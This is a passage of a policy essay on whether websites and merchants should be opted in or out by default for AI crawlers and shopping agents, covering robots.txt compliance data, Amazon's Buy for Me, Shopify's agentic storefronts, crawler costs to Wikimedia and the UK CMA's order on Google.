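| xAI | An ordinary web browser | No | 6 |

The test sites allowed every crawler, so none of these services broke a rule. The results show which operators read robots.txt, and an operator that never reads it can hardly follow it. They don't show whether Anthropic's fetcher would have obeyed a refusal. xAI's requests came from 7,774 IP addresses on about 1,260 networks, and a site owner who wanted to refuse them couldn't have identified them by name or address.

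Chen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which scrapers complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt. If that holds generally, operators are least likely to follow a complete refusal, which is what a closed default usually produces.

A refusal can also fail without anyone disobeying it. Cui and colleagues found 5,880 cases in which a site's rules for an AI developer's crawler conflicted with its rules for Common Crawl, whose archive many developers use. They also found that FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl, contained 197,151 pages from 75 sites whose written policies prohibit AI training. Many of those sites hadn't fully included the prohibition in robots.txt.

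### Counting refusals that operators ignored

The most widely quoted figures come from TollBit, a company that monitors bots for publishers and helps them charge AI companies for access. In TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025), the share of AI bot requests that went against robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. By the last quarter of 2025, the share was 30% overall and 42% for ChatGPT-User, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*.

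Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reported that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers in Europe reached pages that sites disallowed in the first half of 2026. This figure covers only fetchers and only Europe, so it doesn't show that compliance improved. ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and a bot called Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them.

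TollBit counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass. This is a fair measure of whether site owners get what they asked for, but it doesn't separate operators that broke a promise to obey refusals from operators that never made one. It also misses bots that pass themselves off as people, so the real share of bypasses could be higher. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) points out that an agent few sites have refused will have a low count whether or not its operator respects refusals.

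Part of the rise probably comes from a change in the mix of bots. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, TollBit saw training crawls fall by about 15% while visits by fetchers that answer users' questions rose by about 33%. Suppose 5% of training requests and 40% of fetchers' requests go against robots.txt, and the two kinds are equally common at first. Those changes would raise the overall rate from 22.5% to about 26% even if no company changed its behavior. More sites also added refusals, so requests that used to be allowed now count as bypasses. Neither effect seems large enough to explain a jump from 3.3% to 30%.

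TollBit samples its own customers, so its data may not represent the web. In the first half of 2026, the sample included 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. Bots ignored robots.txt nearly three times as often at the median European site as at the median North American one. TollBit also found far more AI scraping in Europe, but Cloudflare and DataDome, another bot-blocking company, don't see the same gap in their traffic.

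There is less direct evidence about training crawlers, because a website owner who sees GPTBot stay away can't tell whether another company has given OpenAI a copy of the site.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Perplexity and Microsoft all say that their main search or training crawlers follow robots.txt. They disagree about what happens when a user asks for a page:

| Company | Program | Stated policy |
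|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | The rules "may not apply", because a person started the visit |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally ignores the file, for the same reason |
| Google | Google-Agent and other user-triggered fetchers | Generally ignore the file, for the same reason |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Follows the file |
| Microsoft | Bingbot, which supplies pages to its Copilot assistant | Follows the file, but this is a promise about a search crawler |

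According to PPC Land, OpenAI removed its promise that ChatGPT-User would obey a website's refusal from its documentation on 9 December 2025, about nine months after Cui and colleagues found the program breaking that promise. Google added Google-Agent to its list of user-triggered fetchers in March 2026. Microsoft's promise about Bingbot doesn't settle what Copilot may do when a user names a particular page.

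The robots.txt standard leaves room for this disagreement. Chen and colleagues note that it defines rules for crawlers, which it calls automated clients, and doesn't mention visits that a user triggers. A company can therefore treat its fetcher as a crawler or as something closer to a browser. The August ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity* gives some support to the browser view, though it concerned an anti-hacking law, not robots.txt.

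Honoring refusals would also close off more pages to some companies than to others. More sites refuse ChatGPT-User than any other AI fetcher, so OpenAI would have to give up many pages. In TollBit's data, only 9% of European sites refuse Claude-User, though 26% of North American sites do. Having fewer refusals to honor may have made Anthropic's promise easier to keep.

The comparison with a browser has a weakness, because a browser shows the page to the person who asked for it. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reused a page fetched for one user to answer questions from others. If one customer asks about a lamp, the shop may see a single visit while the service answers ten people from the copy. The first customer's request justifies the first answer but does not obviously justify the other nine. These services also largely ignored sites' instructions on how long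 others may keep a copy, and some old versions still appeared in answers a day later. The old version of a page may therefore still be in use the day after its owner adds a refusal.

ChatGPT's search index uses a separate crawler, OAI-SearchBot, which OpenAI says follows robots.txt. A website owner who refuses every OpenAI program in robots.txt therefore loses a place in ChatGPT's search results but may still receive visits from ChatGPT-User.

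### Two signals from browsers

Web users have also tried to refuse tracking by sending a signal. In 2009, privacy researchers proposed Do Not Track, a browser setting that added a message to every request asking the website not to track the visitor. By 2012 the major browsers offered it. No law required websites to obey, and the World Wide Web Consortium spent years trying to get advertisers, browser makers and privacy groups to agree on what obeying would mean.

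A default setting did much to undermine Do Not Track, a browser signal that asks websites not to track the user. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal unless the user turned it off. Advertising groups objected that a signal nobody had chosen didn't express a preference, and one of the draft standard's leading authors wrote a change to the widely used Apache web server that made it ignore the signal from that browser. Microsoft gave up the default in 2015, but by then most websites were ignoring the signal from everyone. The working group developing the standard closed in 2019 without finishing it. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year, partly because trackers could use it to help recognize a person's browser.

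Global Privacy Control, which a group of browser makers, publishers and researchers launched in 2020, works in almost the same way, but California's privacy rules require businesses to treat it as a valid request to stop selling or sharing the visitor's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case brought by the state's attorney general, who accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. Colorado, Connecticut and several other states now also require businesses to honor such signals. Some businesses still don't, and in September 2025 regulators in California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint effort to find them.

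Colorado's rules also deal with the problem that ruined Do Not Track. A signal that is on by default in preinstalled software doesn't count as the user's choice. If people install a tool that its maker promotes as a way to protect their privacy, the signal counts even if they never touched the setting.

AI developers could object, as advertisers once did, that a refusal is not the owner's own choice if Cloudflare writes it for an owner who only ticked a statement about ads. Colorado's approach suggests that the law could specify what an owner must do for a provider's refusal to count as the owner's own. Neither the EU's rules on refusing data mining nor its code of practice clearly covers an agent that fetches one page for one person, and the United States has no comparable federal law on robots.txt.

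### Agreeing on what a refusal means

Making refusals legally binding would do little if operators and website owners understood them differently. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a new file in which sites would set terms and prices for agents. The IETF's drafts on AI preferences are narrower and would define a shared vocabulary for a few uses, but the working group hasn't agreed on it yet.

Some conditions are impractical to include in the vocabulary because of how AI models work. Nottingham and Krishnan describe owners who want to set conditions such as "non-commercial only" or "no military uses". A developer can't apply these once a general-purpose model has learned from the page, because the model uses everything it has learned for every task. The developer would have to leave the page out of training or train a separate model for each combination of conditions. Participants at the 2024 workshop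 generally agreed that a complex vocabulary was unlikely to succeed.

In November 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed a proposed robots.txt token for refusing AI training, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*. They promised to honor it on different timetables, but compliance is voluntary. The token covers training, for which these companies already accepted refusals, and does not resolve the dispute over whether a website's refusal applies when an AI visits at a user's request.

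Publishers had similar doubts in 2025, when Cloudflare let sites state separate preferences for search, AI answers and training. In Digiday's *Cloudflare updates robots.txt for the AI era*, a news executive saw no sign that Google and others would follow these preferences. Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company that works with independent publishers, still thought they were useful because a site could use its clearly stated terms in court.

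### Proving who is asking

The 2024 workshop left crawler identification, enforcement and auditing out of the first round of standards work. But a website owner can't apply a rule for GPTBot without knowing which visitor is GPTBot, and the name in a request isn't reliable evidence because any program can send any name.

Cloudflare and engineers at the IETF are working on signed requests, an approach known as Web Bot Auth. A bot's operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key on its own site. The bot signs each request, and the signature covers the address of the site it is visiting and an expiry time. The website looks up the public key and checks the signature. Without the private key, no one else can produce a valid signature, and one copied from one site's logs won't work at another site.

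A signature identifies who sent a request but doesn't show whether the sender will keep its promises. The sender is whoever runs the bot, which may be a contractor working for several AI companies. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare therefore wants intermediaries to name the company they are working for and say what it intends to do with the page.

Websites and the services that protect them can penalize a company once they can identify its crawlers. In 2025 Cloudflare reported that Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers that looked like ordinary browsers, in addition to its declared ones, and removed the company from its list of verified bots. Perplexity disputed the report. Losing verified status matters because Cloudflare filters so much of the web's traffic.

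Cloudflare's conditions for mixed-use crawlers, described earlier, go further by asking operators for evidence. According to PPC Land (2026), operators that won't supply it stay blocked wherever a site disallows training. The most demanding condition requires operators to report which pages they made available for training. This addresses workshop participants' most common complaint about trust, that nobody could check whether operators honored preferences. But the operator writes the report, so websites still have to trust the operator unless someone audits the report.

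In June 2026 Britain's competition regulator imposed a binding conduct requirement on Google concerning publishers. The main obligations are due to take legal force on 3 December. Google began testing a control that removes a whole site from its AI summaries, and controls for single pages are due in March 2027.

### Saying what an agent may do

A shop that knows whose agent is visiting still needs a way to state what the agent may do there. Marro and colleagues designed their permissions file for this. A site can use it to set rules for particular buttons and forms, and to add instructions in ordinary language, such as requiring the name of any account an agent creates to end in "_bot". The file can also direct agents to a separate interface built for software, which is more reliable than clicking through pages designed for people.

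Marro and colleagues expect AI developers to follow websites' rules for agents for the same reason search engines followed robots.txt, because both sides gain from cooperating. If a customer wants to buy a lamp and the shop wants to sell it, the agent's developer has little reason to ignore the shop's rule about confirming payment. They don't expect every site to want this arrangement, especially sites that need people to see their ads. A user may also want something the site forbids, such as buying 20 tickets when the limit is four, and the developer must then choose between serving the user and following the site's rules. The plan also depends on sites being able to recognize agents that break the rules.

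### Why a closed default needs identification more

Some large publishers now refuse every bot they haven't approved. Reuters and Time had done this by June (Southern, 2026, *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*), and the Wall Street Journal had by November (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*). Although these publishers chose their rule, enforcing it raises the same difficulty as enforcing a closed default for owners who have chosen nothing.

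Suppose 50 companies run AI crawlers and the lamp seller objects to five of them. Under an open default, the shop needs to recognize those five, and only they gain by hiding who they are. Under a closed default with five approved crawlers, the other 45 have a reason to hide, by using an approved crawler's name or posing as a customer. Signatures would stop them from using an approved name. But most of the shop's visitors are people, who don't sign anything, so the shop can't turn away every visitor without a signature.

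A shop that wanted to block disguised bots would have to guess which visitors are bots. Suppose it gets 10,000 visits from people and 400 from disguised bots a day, and its software catches 90% of the bot visits but wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. It blocks 360 bot visits and 100 human visits, and lets 40 bot visits through. More than a fifth of the visits it blocks are from potential customers. An owner who allows bots by default and objects to none doesn't need the software.

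A closed default can also put bots that identify themselves at a disadvantage, because they are blocked while a bot that looks like Chrome gets in. TollBit wants regulators to make automated agents identify themselves. Without such a rule, or some other penalty for hiding, a closed default could easily lead to more disguised bots.

### The cost to privacy

One objection to checking bots' identities is that websites will end up checking people's identities too. If sites admit signed bots and treat unsigned visitors with suspicion, they will ask more of those visitors to log in or prove that they are human. That burden falls hardest on people who use unusual browsers, hide their location or rely on assistive software.

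Signing is a particular problem for agents that run on a customer's own computer. If every copy of a shopping agent signs with the same key, someone will extract the key and use it for other bots. If each copy has its own key, any shop that sees it can recognize the customer again, and shops could share what they know about the customer, so the key would work like a tracking cookie that the customer can't delete.

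Privacy Pass, a cryptographic scheme the IETF published in 2024, is a partial solution. An issuer checks a visitor once and hands out tokens that a website can verify but can't link to the person who received them. The lamp shop could learn that a trusted company vouches for an agent without learning whose agent it is. But the issuer would decide who gets tokens. A blind customer who reads the shop's pages through an agent a friend wrote would need an issuer willing to vouch for software that only one person uses.

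## Whether merchants are enrolled in agent sales by default

A shop that lets AI agents onto its website may end up selling to them. Unlike a crawler copying a product page, an agent placing an order creates work for the owner, who has to find the item, sell it at the price the customer saw, ship it, answer questions about it and perhaps take it back. The owner may do all this without knowing that an agent placed the order.

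A default that works for letting agents read web pages may be a bad one for agent sales. Yet Amazon and Shopify have both enrolled merchants in agent sales by default, leaving them to opt out. Shopify enrolled shops that pay for its software, while Amazon enrolled shops that had chosen not to sell on Amazon.

### Two ways for an agent to buy a lamp

Amazon has two features for buying from other companies' websites. Shop Direct lists their products in Amazon's search results and links to the seller, while Buy for Me sends an agent to make the purchase. According to Amazon and GeekWire, Buy for Me works roughly like this:

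1. Amazon takes product details and prices from the shop's public pages and shows them in its own search results, labeled as coming from another store.
2. The customer taps "Buy for Me" and confirms the address, shipping, taxes and payment card on an Amazon page.
3. Amazon's agent goes to the shop's website and completes the purchase with the customer's details.
4. The shop receives the order with the customer's name and address, and handles delivery, returns and questions.

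The shop's owner has no part in this until the fourth step, and even then the order looks much like any other.

The other way is a checkout protocol, a shared format in which an AI service and a shop's computers exchange orders. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published one in 2025, and Google introduced another, developed with Shopify and several retailers, in January 2026. The details differ, but a purchase goes roughly as follows:

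1. The shop supplies the AI service with a list of products, prices and stock.
2. The customer asks for a lamp and picks one in the chat.
3. The service asks the shop's checkout system for the total, including tax and shipping.
4. The customer approves, and the service passes on the payment details.
5. The shop's system accepts or rejects the order, and the shop can see which service sent it.

Google's *Shopify Merchant Addendum* describes sales that Google completes inside its own service, using Shopify's interface. Google then sends the merchant the information needed to fill the order.

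A protocol prevents many mistakes because the price and stock come from the shop's own system at the time of sale. Amazon says it also checks the shop's website before buying, but merchants still received orders for things they didn't have. A protocol doesn't guarantee consent, because the company that runs a shop's software can connect the shop without asking. A platform that copies a shop's listings could also ask permission first.

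### What small shops found on Amazon

Angie Chua, founder of the stationery brand Bobo Design Studio, had always avoided selling on Amazon. In late December 2025 she noticed unusual orders from email addresses at buyforme.amazon, many for products that were out of stock or discontinued. Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026) describes her case and those of four other merchants who had not agreed to having their products listed.

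Chua posted a video about it on 28 December, and other owners then searched Amazon for their own brands. Amanda Stewart, who runs the children's clothing company Mochi Kids, found her catalog of 4,000 products there. She had received about 16 Buy for Me orders since November and had shipped some before realizing where they came from. Emi Moon, who sells digital art, found her whole shop listed there, including the gift cards.

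Some of the listings were wrong. Amazon showed one of Chua's vinyl stickers with a photo of pants, which she has never sold. Amazon said it doesn't generate images of brands' products, and it is unclear where the picture came from. Hitchcock Paper, a stationery store in Virginia, received orders for a stress ball it didn't sell, according to Bizcommunity's *Online retailers push back against Amazon's Shop Direct*.

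Accurate listings also caused trouble. Mochi Kids stocks products from an independent brand that doesn't allow its goods on Amazon, and Stewart had to reassure the brand that she hadn't listed them there. Many small brands include this ban in their contracts with shops, so an unrequested listing can make a shop look as if it has breached its contract.

Sammy Gorin, an artist in New York, sells paper goods to retailers through a password-protected part of her website. Retailers must submit certificates to buy without paying sales tax. Gorin was able to order one of the wholesale products through Amazon's Buy for Me. If ordinary shoppers could do the same, she might owe the tax, and her retail customers could see how much less shops pay. Amazon says it uses public information, so perhaps the password did not cover every page. Her case is still the most serious, because she had used a password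 to keep the public out.

Modern Retail reported 145 responses to Chua's survey of affected businesses, and Bizcommunity reported that more than 180 businesses had contacted her. Nobody checked these reports independently, but the true number of affected businesses was probably much higher, since owners mostly learned about the listings from her video.

Merchants could leave by emailing Amazon. Chua emailed, and Amazon took her products down within a few days, although she said some incomplete listings remained, with jumbled titles that might draw searches away from her own site. A seller quoted in Value Added Resource's *Amazon’s “Buy For Me” Agentic AI Sparks Backlash* complained that shops couldn't opt out or tell which orders came from Amazon. Chua had done both, so these complaints were overstated, but a merchant had to notice the email address on an order and then find the instructions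 on Amazon's website.

### Amazon's reply and what it changed

Amazon replied that it was testing the features, that they helped small businesses reach new customers and that merchants had given positive feedback. It charged no commission and promised to remove any merchant who asked. The reply didn't address the main complaint, that Amazon hadn't asked merchants before enrolling them.

Some merchants were pleased. Ecommerce Badassery's *Amazon Doubling Down on Shop Direct & Buy for Me Programs* mentions a seller who received 38 orders between October and January without a problem. She was glad to reach people who might not have found her otherwise, and initially planned to stay enrolled.

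Amazon was meanwhile suing Perplexity for sending an agent into Amazon's store. When Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September 2026, it complained that Meta had given no notice and had no authorization (James, 2026, *Amazon asks Meta to remove it from the Muse AI agent experience*). Amazon had given Stewart no notice either. Amazon's best defense is that its orders carry a recognizable email address, whereas it accuses Perplexity of disguising its agent. That makes Amazon's agent easier for merchants to refuse, but it doesn't explain why Meta needed authorization and Amazon didn't.

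A maker quoted by Artisans Cooperative, a group of craft sellers, compared Amazon's Buy for Me to DoorDash putting small restaurants on its app without permission. Amazon had used food delivery apps as its example of companies that respect a business's decision.

In March 2026 Amazon began letting merchants send it their catalogs through companies that already distribute product data to other shopping sites. This should reduce errors, since prices and stock come from the merchant. Amanda Doerr, an Amazon vice president, said Amazon would otherwise have to gather the data from public web pages (Modern Retail, *Marketplace Briefing*, 2026). In November Amazon added a free portal where merchants confirm that they own their website, connect a catalog and see which products are visible to customers (Schock, *Amazon Shop Direct*, 2026). They can leave at any time.

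In March, Amazon gave merchants a way to join but didn't say it would stop listing those who hadn't, so PPC Land seems too generous in calling the change a move to an opt-in model. Amazon announced at the same time that Shop Direct already covered more than 400,000 merchants, few of whom can have joined through the new route. Customers could buy tens of millions of products through Buy for Me, up from about 500,000 in November, an increase of at least 40-fold while merchants were complaining about the feature.

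### Shopify's defaults

Shopify gathers product information from its merchants' stores into a database called Shopify Catalog, which AI services can search. It includes eligible products automatically, and merchants can't opt out of the catalog itself. They can only stop particular AI services from using their product information in it.

A second feature, Agentic Storefronts, connects the catalog to those services and is also "enabled automatically for eligible stores", according to Shopify's *Agentic Storefronts* page. Shopify's May 2026 notice, *A new home for Agentic Storefronts in your admin*, names ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Shopify's own Shop app among the services with automatic access.

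Merchants who want to choose for themselves must switch to manual management. The vendor Bily points out that this setting also determines whether Shopify adds new AI services without a separate review. A merchant who checks the list today and leaves it on automatic may be selling through another service next year. Product data and payment have separate controls, so the lamp seller could let an AI service show the lamps but send customers back to the shop to pay.

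Customers who shop through ChatGPT pay on the merchant's own site, according to OpenAI's *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT*. Until March 2026, OpenAI offered payment inside the chat, which Shopify merchants had to opt in to and which carried a 4% fee, according to HyperSKU's *Shopify AI in 2026*. Merchants were therefore excluded from in-chat payment by default, and the later default that includes them applies only to showing their products.

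The default for Google is less clear. HyperSKU tells merchants they have to turn on Google's AI Mode manually, but Shopify's Agentic Storefronts page lists Google among the services and describes enrollment as automatic. The difference matters because Google can complete the purchase itself.

Enrollment also has legal consequences, because under Shopify's *Agentic Storefronts Supplemental Terms of Service* a participating merchant accepts the terms of every AI service enabled for the store. With automatic enrollment, the lamp seller could formally be bound by Google's terms without having read them. Shopify can also widen what merchants have agreed to. Shugert (2026), an e-commerce agency, reported that from 25 May Shopify would let AI companies use catalog data in more ways, to improve rankings and recommendations. Shopify notified merchants in advance, which Amazon hadn't done with Buy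 for Me.

### Protocols, card networks and marketplaces

The protocols from OpenAI and Google are formally opt-in, because nothing happens until someone sets up the shop's side. Shopify can do this for its stores, but merchants that use other software may have to do it themselves. commercetools' *Configure Agentic Channels* describes a system in which each connection links one store to one AI platform, so a shop joins platforms one at a time. Shopify enrolls its existing customers by default, while brands whose stores run on other software can join its catalog by signing up for its separate Agentic plan.

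Visa and Mastercard launched programs for agent payments in 2025. The card network gives the agent a token that stands in for the card number and works only within limits the cardholder has approved. The cardholder has to opt in, but a shop that accepts cards could probably receive these payments without enrolling in anything, because both networks designed them to work with merchants' existing card systems as far as possible. The shop would need to do some work, or have its network provider do it, to recognize the agent and treat its orders differently.

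Marketplaces can also decide for their sellers. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has barred shopping agents, and any automated process that places orders without human review, unless eBay has expressly permitted them. Amazon blocked Muse and, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. Independent sellers make more than 60% of the sales in Amazon's store. Some of them might want to sell to Muse's users, but they have no setting to allow Muse.

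| Where the merchant sells | If the merchant does nothing | What the merchant can change |
|---|---|---|
| Own website, never joined Amazon | Amazon may list the products and send an agent to buy them | Ask Amazon to remove them |
| Shopify store | AI services can show eligible products | Block individual services or turn off direct checkout, but not leave the catalog |
| Store on commercetools | AI platforms have no connection to the store | Connect platforms one at a time |
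| Amazon's marketplace | Amazon keeps out agents such as Muse | Nothing |
| eBay | Agents need eBay's permission | Nothing |

### Would most merchants agree?

Shopify (2025) defends automatic enrollment by saying that most brands can't keep up with new AI services. A shop with two employees won't build a connection to each service, and under an opt-in rule it might never opt in. Its owner pays for a Shopify store to sell things, so Shopify has good reason to guess that they want more customers. In Ayres and Gertner's terms, automatic enrollment is the default that most parties would have wanted.

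The same guess is much weaker for Amazon. Many shop owners have never heard of robots.txt, but they know about Amazon and can easily join its marketplace. A brand that has sold online for nine years without joining has probably decided against it. Chua, Stewart and Moon all had reasons for staying away, such as counterfeits, resellers and Amazon's reputation. Other shops may have stayed out only because of the fees, and might welcome a free listing. Amazon could have emailed the shops to ask, using the addresses on the websites it was copying.

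Losing control can also hurt a merchant even when every order is correct. Zectox's *Shopify Agentic Storefronts in 2026* (2026) warns that AI channels affect how a shop's customized checkout behaves and what data the merchant gets about visitors. A lamp shop that offers gift wrapping or a matching bulb at checkout may not be able to offer them in a chat. A customer who arrives through Amazon's relay address is also harder to add to a mailing list, so the shop may make only one sale to that person.

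Shop Direct may not stay free for merchants. Doerr declined to say whether Amazon plans to make money from it. If Amazon starts charging a fee, merchants who already depend on agent orders will find it harder to leave than it would have been to decline if Amazon had asked them at the start.

Defenders of enrolling merchants by default can argue that sales, unlike AI training, are reversible, but that helps only if the owner notices that agents are placing orders, and Stewart filled several before she noticed. The default would be much easier to defend if every order included the name of the agent that placed it and instructions for refusing future orders.

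### What the missing numbers would show

The merchant's gain depends on how many agent orders are extra sales, meaning sales it wouldn't otherwise have made, and how many go wrong. Suppose the lamp shop earns $12 on an extra sale and loses $30 on an order that goes wrong, counting postage, refunds and time. If half of the correct orders are extra sales, a correct order is worth $6 on average, and the shop gains if fewer than about 17% of orders go wrong. If only a tenth are extra sales, a correct order is worth $1.20 and the limit falls to about 4%. A 4% fee, which was OpenAI's rate, would cost $1.60 on a $40 lamp, so in the second case the shop would lose money even if no order went wrong.

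Neither Amazon nor Shopify has published these figures. The seller's 38 good orders are encouraging, but they are statistically compatible with an error rate of almost 8%. Amazon can't tell whether the customers it sends to other sites through Shop Direct buy anything, according to Modern Retail. But it places Buy for Me orders itself, so it could report how often merchants cancel them. Shopify records sales by AI channel, so it could compare cancellations and returns on those sales with those for the same products bought directly. Either company could measure extra sales by leaving out a random group of shops for a few months and checking whether their total sales fell behind those of the other shops.

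The opt-out rate could easily mislead, though it is the figure defenders of an open default are most likely to cite. If 180 of 400,000 merchants objected, that would be fewer than one in 2,000, but most of the others may not have known that Amazon had listed them. Amazon could write to a random 5,000 of them, explain the listing and include a link to opt out. If 2% left, the default would look like a fair guess at what merchants want, but if 40% left, Amazon would have good reason to ask the remaining merchants before selling any more of their products.

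## Which default is fairer to small parties

Amazon could write to 5,000 merchants for almost nothing, but each merchant would have to read the message, find out what Buy for Me is and make a decision. Every default divides work between the parties in a similar way, and the work is hardest for people with little time or money. But small parties don't all want the same default. A local news site wants readers or payment, while a start-up building a search engine or an AI model needs access to other people's pages. A volunteer project, such as a free encyclopedia, may be happy for anyone to copy its work but has to pay for the servers.

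### What crawlers cost volunteer projects

The Wikimedia Foundation runs Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons, a library of images and videos that anyone may reuse. By April 2025, its bandwidth use for multimedia downloads had grown 50% since January 2024, and the Foundation blamed programs collecting material to train AI, according to Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers*. The Foundation also said that bots were responsible for 65% of its most expensive traffic but only about 35% of page views, according to The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors.

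Bots cost more to serve than people because they request different pages. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* explains that the foundation stores copies of pages in five caching centers around the world. People mostly request popular pages, which can usually be served from a nearby copy. Crawlers request everything, including pages that hardly anyone opens, so their requests are more likely to go on to one of two main data centers. If bots make 35% of the views and 65% of the expensive ones, a bot's view is about three and a half times as likely to be expensive as a person's: (65/35) ÷ (35/65).

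Smaller projects have had the same trouble. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for open-source software, reported in 2024 that a single crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month and cost it more than $5,000. Sites that host source code are especially exposed because they can produce a page for every file at every past version. A project with 1,000 files and 10,000 versions has up to 10 million such pages, most of which nobody will read.

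An opt-in rule for reuse would not help Wikimedia, whose licenses already let people copy its work. An opt-in rule for fetching would reduce the load on its servers if a network provider enforced it, but might also keep out search engines that Wikimedia wants. The Foundation needs crawlers to slow down or use the bulk copies it already publishes, and a yes-or-no default can't require either. The lamp shop, by contrast, probably pays its software company a flat monthly fee and isn't billed for crawler traffic.

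### What sites get back

Search engines have always used websites' resources too, but they sent visitors in return. Cloudflare found in July 2025 that Google crawled about five pages for every visit it sent to a website, OpenAI about 1,100 and Anthropic about 38,000.

These ratios change quickly. Anthropic's was nearly 290,000 in January of the same year, before Claude could search the web for most users. The ratios also make AI companies look somewhat worse than they are, because some visits from phone apps don't show where they came from. But even a tenfold error would leave OpenAI far behind Google, so a small publisher that depends on visits gets very little from admitting AI crawlers.

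A site may still lose traffic by refusing AI crawlers. The 7% fall that PPC Land reported comes from Zhao and Berman's *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), which followed 30 large newspaper sites. About three-quarters of these sites refused AI crawlers in robots.txt, mostly in the second half of 2023. Because they did so at different times, Zhao and Berman could compare each site that refused with sites that hadn't done so yet or never did. Within six weeks of refusing, traffic to the sites that refused had fallen 7% relative to the others.

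Zhao and Berman found a fall of about this size in three separate sets of traffic data. One tracks browsing by a panel of American households, so the missing visitors were probably people and not just blocked bots. But in their main analysis the fall was clearly larger than chance in only one of the three data sets, and after about 20 weeks they could no longer distinguish it from zero.

The result for smaller sites was different:

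| News sites, ranked by traffic | Estimated change in visits after refusing AI crawlers | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | −7% | −14% to +1% |
| 51 to 100 | −3% | −13% to +8% |
| 101 to 500 | +2% | −9% to +14% |

Zhao and Berman think the large papers lost visits mainly because chatbots named them less often as a source, so fewer readers went to them directly. A site that chatbots seldom name has few such visits to lose. But traffic figures for smaller sites are less accurate, and even the 500th site on the list is much bigger than a typical local paper. The study also stops in May 2024, when far fewer people got their news from chatbots. It suggests that small news sites would have lost few readers in 2023 under a closed default for AI crawlers, but it can't show how many they would lose now.

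The large publishers also responded by adding interactive features, which AI models can't easily reproduce. The number of these features on their pages grew by 68% relative to retail sites. A newspaper with three reporters would struggle to do the same.

### The bind that Google creates

Blocking OpenAI's crawler does little harm to a small site, but blocking Google's could ruin it. Googlebot builds the index for Google's ordinary search results, and Google's AI search features use the same index. These features include AI Overviews, which are summaries shown above the ordinary links, and AI Mode, a version of search that works like a chatbot. Disallowing Google-Extended in robots.txt affects Google's other AI products but not these two. Until this year, every method a publisher could use to keep its text out of AI Overviews also removed the excerpt from its ordinary search listing or removed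 the listing altogether.

Publishers object that readers who get an answer from an AI summary don't click through to their sites. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that didn't. The summaries probably didn't cause the whole gap, since they tend to appear for questions that a sentence or two can answer.

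A small publisher is also easy to replace. If ten sites report on the same council meeting and one withdraws, Google can summarize the other nine. That site loses its place in the summary, and readers get much the same answer.

### What competition authorities have done

In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to set rules specifically for Google. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), published on 3 June, orders Google to let publishers withhold their pages from its AI features without being penalised in ordinary search results. It counts anyone who makes content available on the web as a publisher, so it covers a small shop with a website as well as the *Financial Times*.

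The opt-out must cover both training and grounding (using a page to answer a particular question). Google must show publishers how often its AI features display their pages and how often people click on them, and it must take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly. The order applies to what people in Britain see, wherever the publisher is. Google announced that it would offer the opt-out worldwide (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*). Most of the order is now in force, but controls for single pages are still to come.

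The CMA kept an opt-out default, so pages whose owners never hear of the control stay available to Google's AI features. Several respondents, including the *Daily Mail*'s owner, wanted Google to have to get explicit consent. The CMA replied that its order deals with Google's power in search and that the government is handling copyright separately.

The CMA also declined to make Google run separate crawlers for search and AI, though it thought this would work about as well. Googlebot made about half of all crawler requests in May 2025, and a second crawler on that scale would be expensive for Google and would add a little traffic at every site. Some publishers said they would hardly notice the extra load and doubted Google's cost estimates. The decision is easier to defend when considering volunteer projects, which are already short of server capacity and would have had to serve both crawlers.

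The order doesn't require Google to remove pages from models already trained on them, and it still lets Google use withheld pages that turn up in open datasets. Publishers asked for an independent audit at the start, but the CMA will rely on reports from Google, every six months in the first year, and can investigate if it has doubts. The reports must include the number of publishers using the controls, which should give the first good figures on who refuses.

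### Will small publishers use the opt-out?

Publishers have so far been cautious about opting out of Google's AI features. In November, Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* that some, including the *Daily Mail* and *Trusted Reviews*, wanted to see how many clicks the features sent them before opting out. One site opted out to measure the effect and found a possible rise in clicks on its ordinary listings, according to Southern (2026) in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*.

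Suppose a site gets 1,000 clicks a day from Google, 210 of them through AI features. If a third of those readers would click an ordinary listing instead, the site would lose 140 clicks a day, or 14%, by opting out of those features. A big publisher could opt out one part of its website for a month and measure the loss. A local paper may not get enough clicks to tell a real fall from an ordinary bad month.

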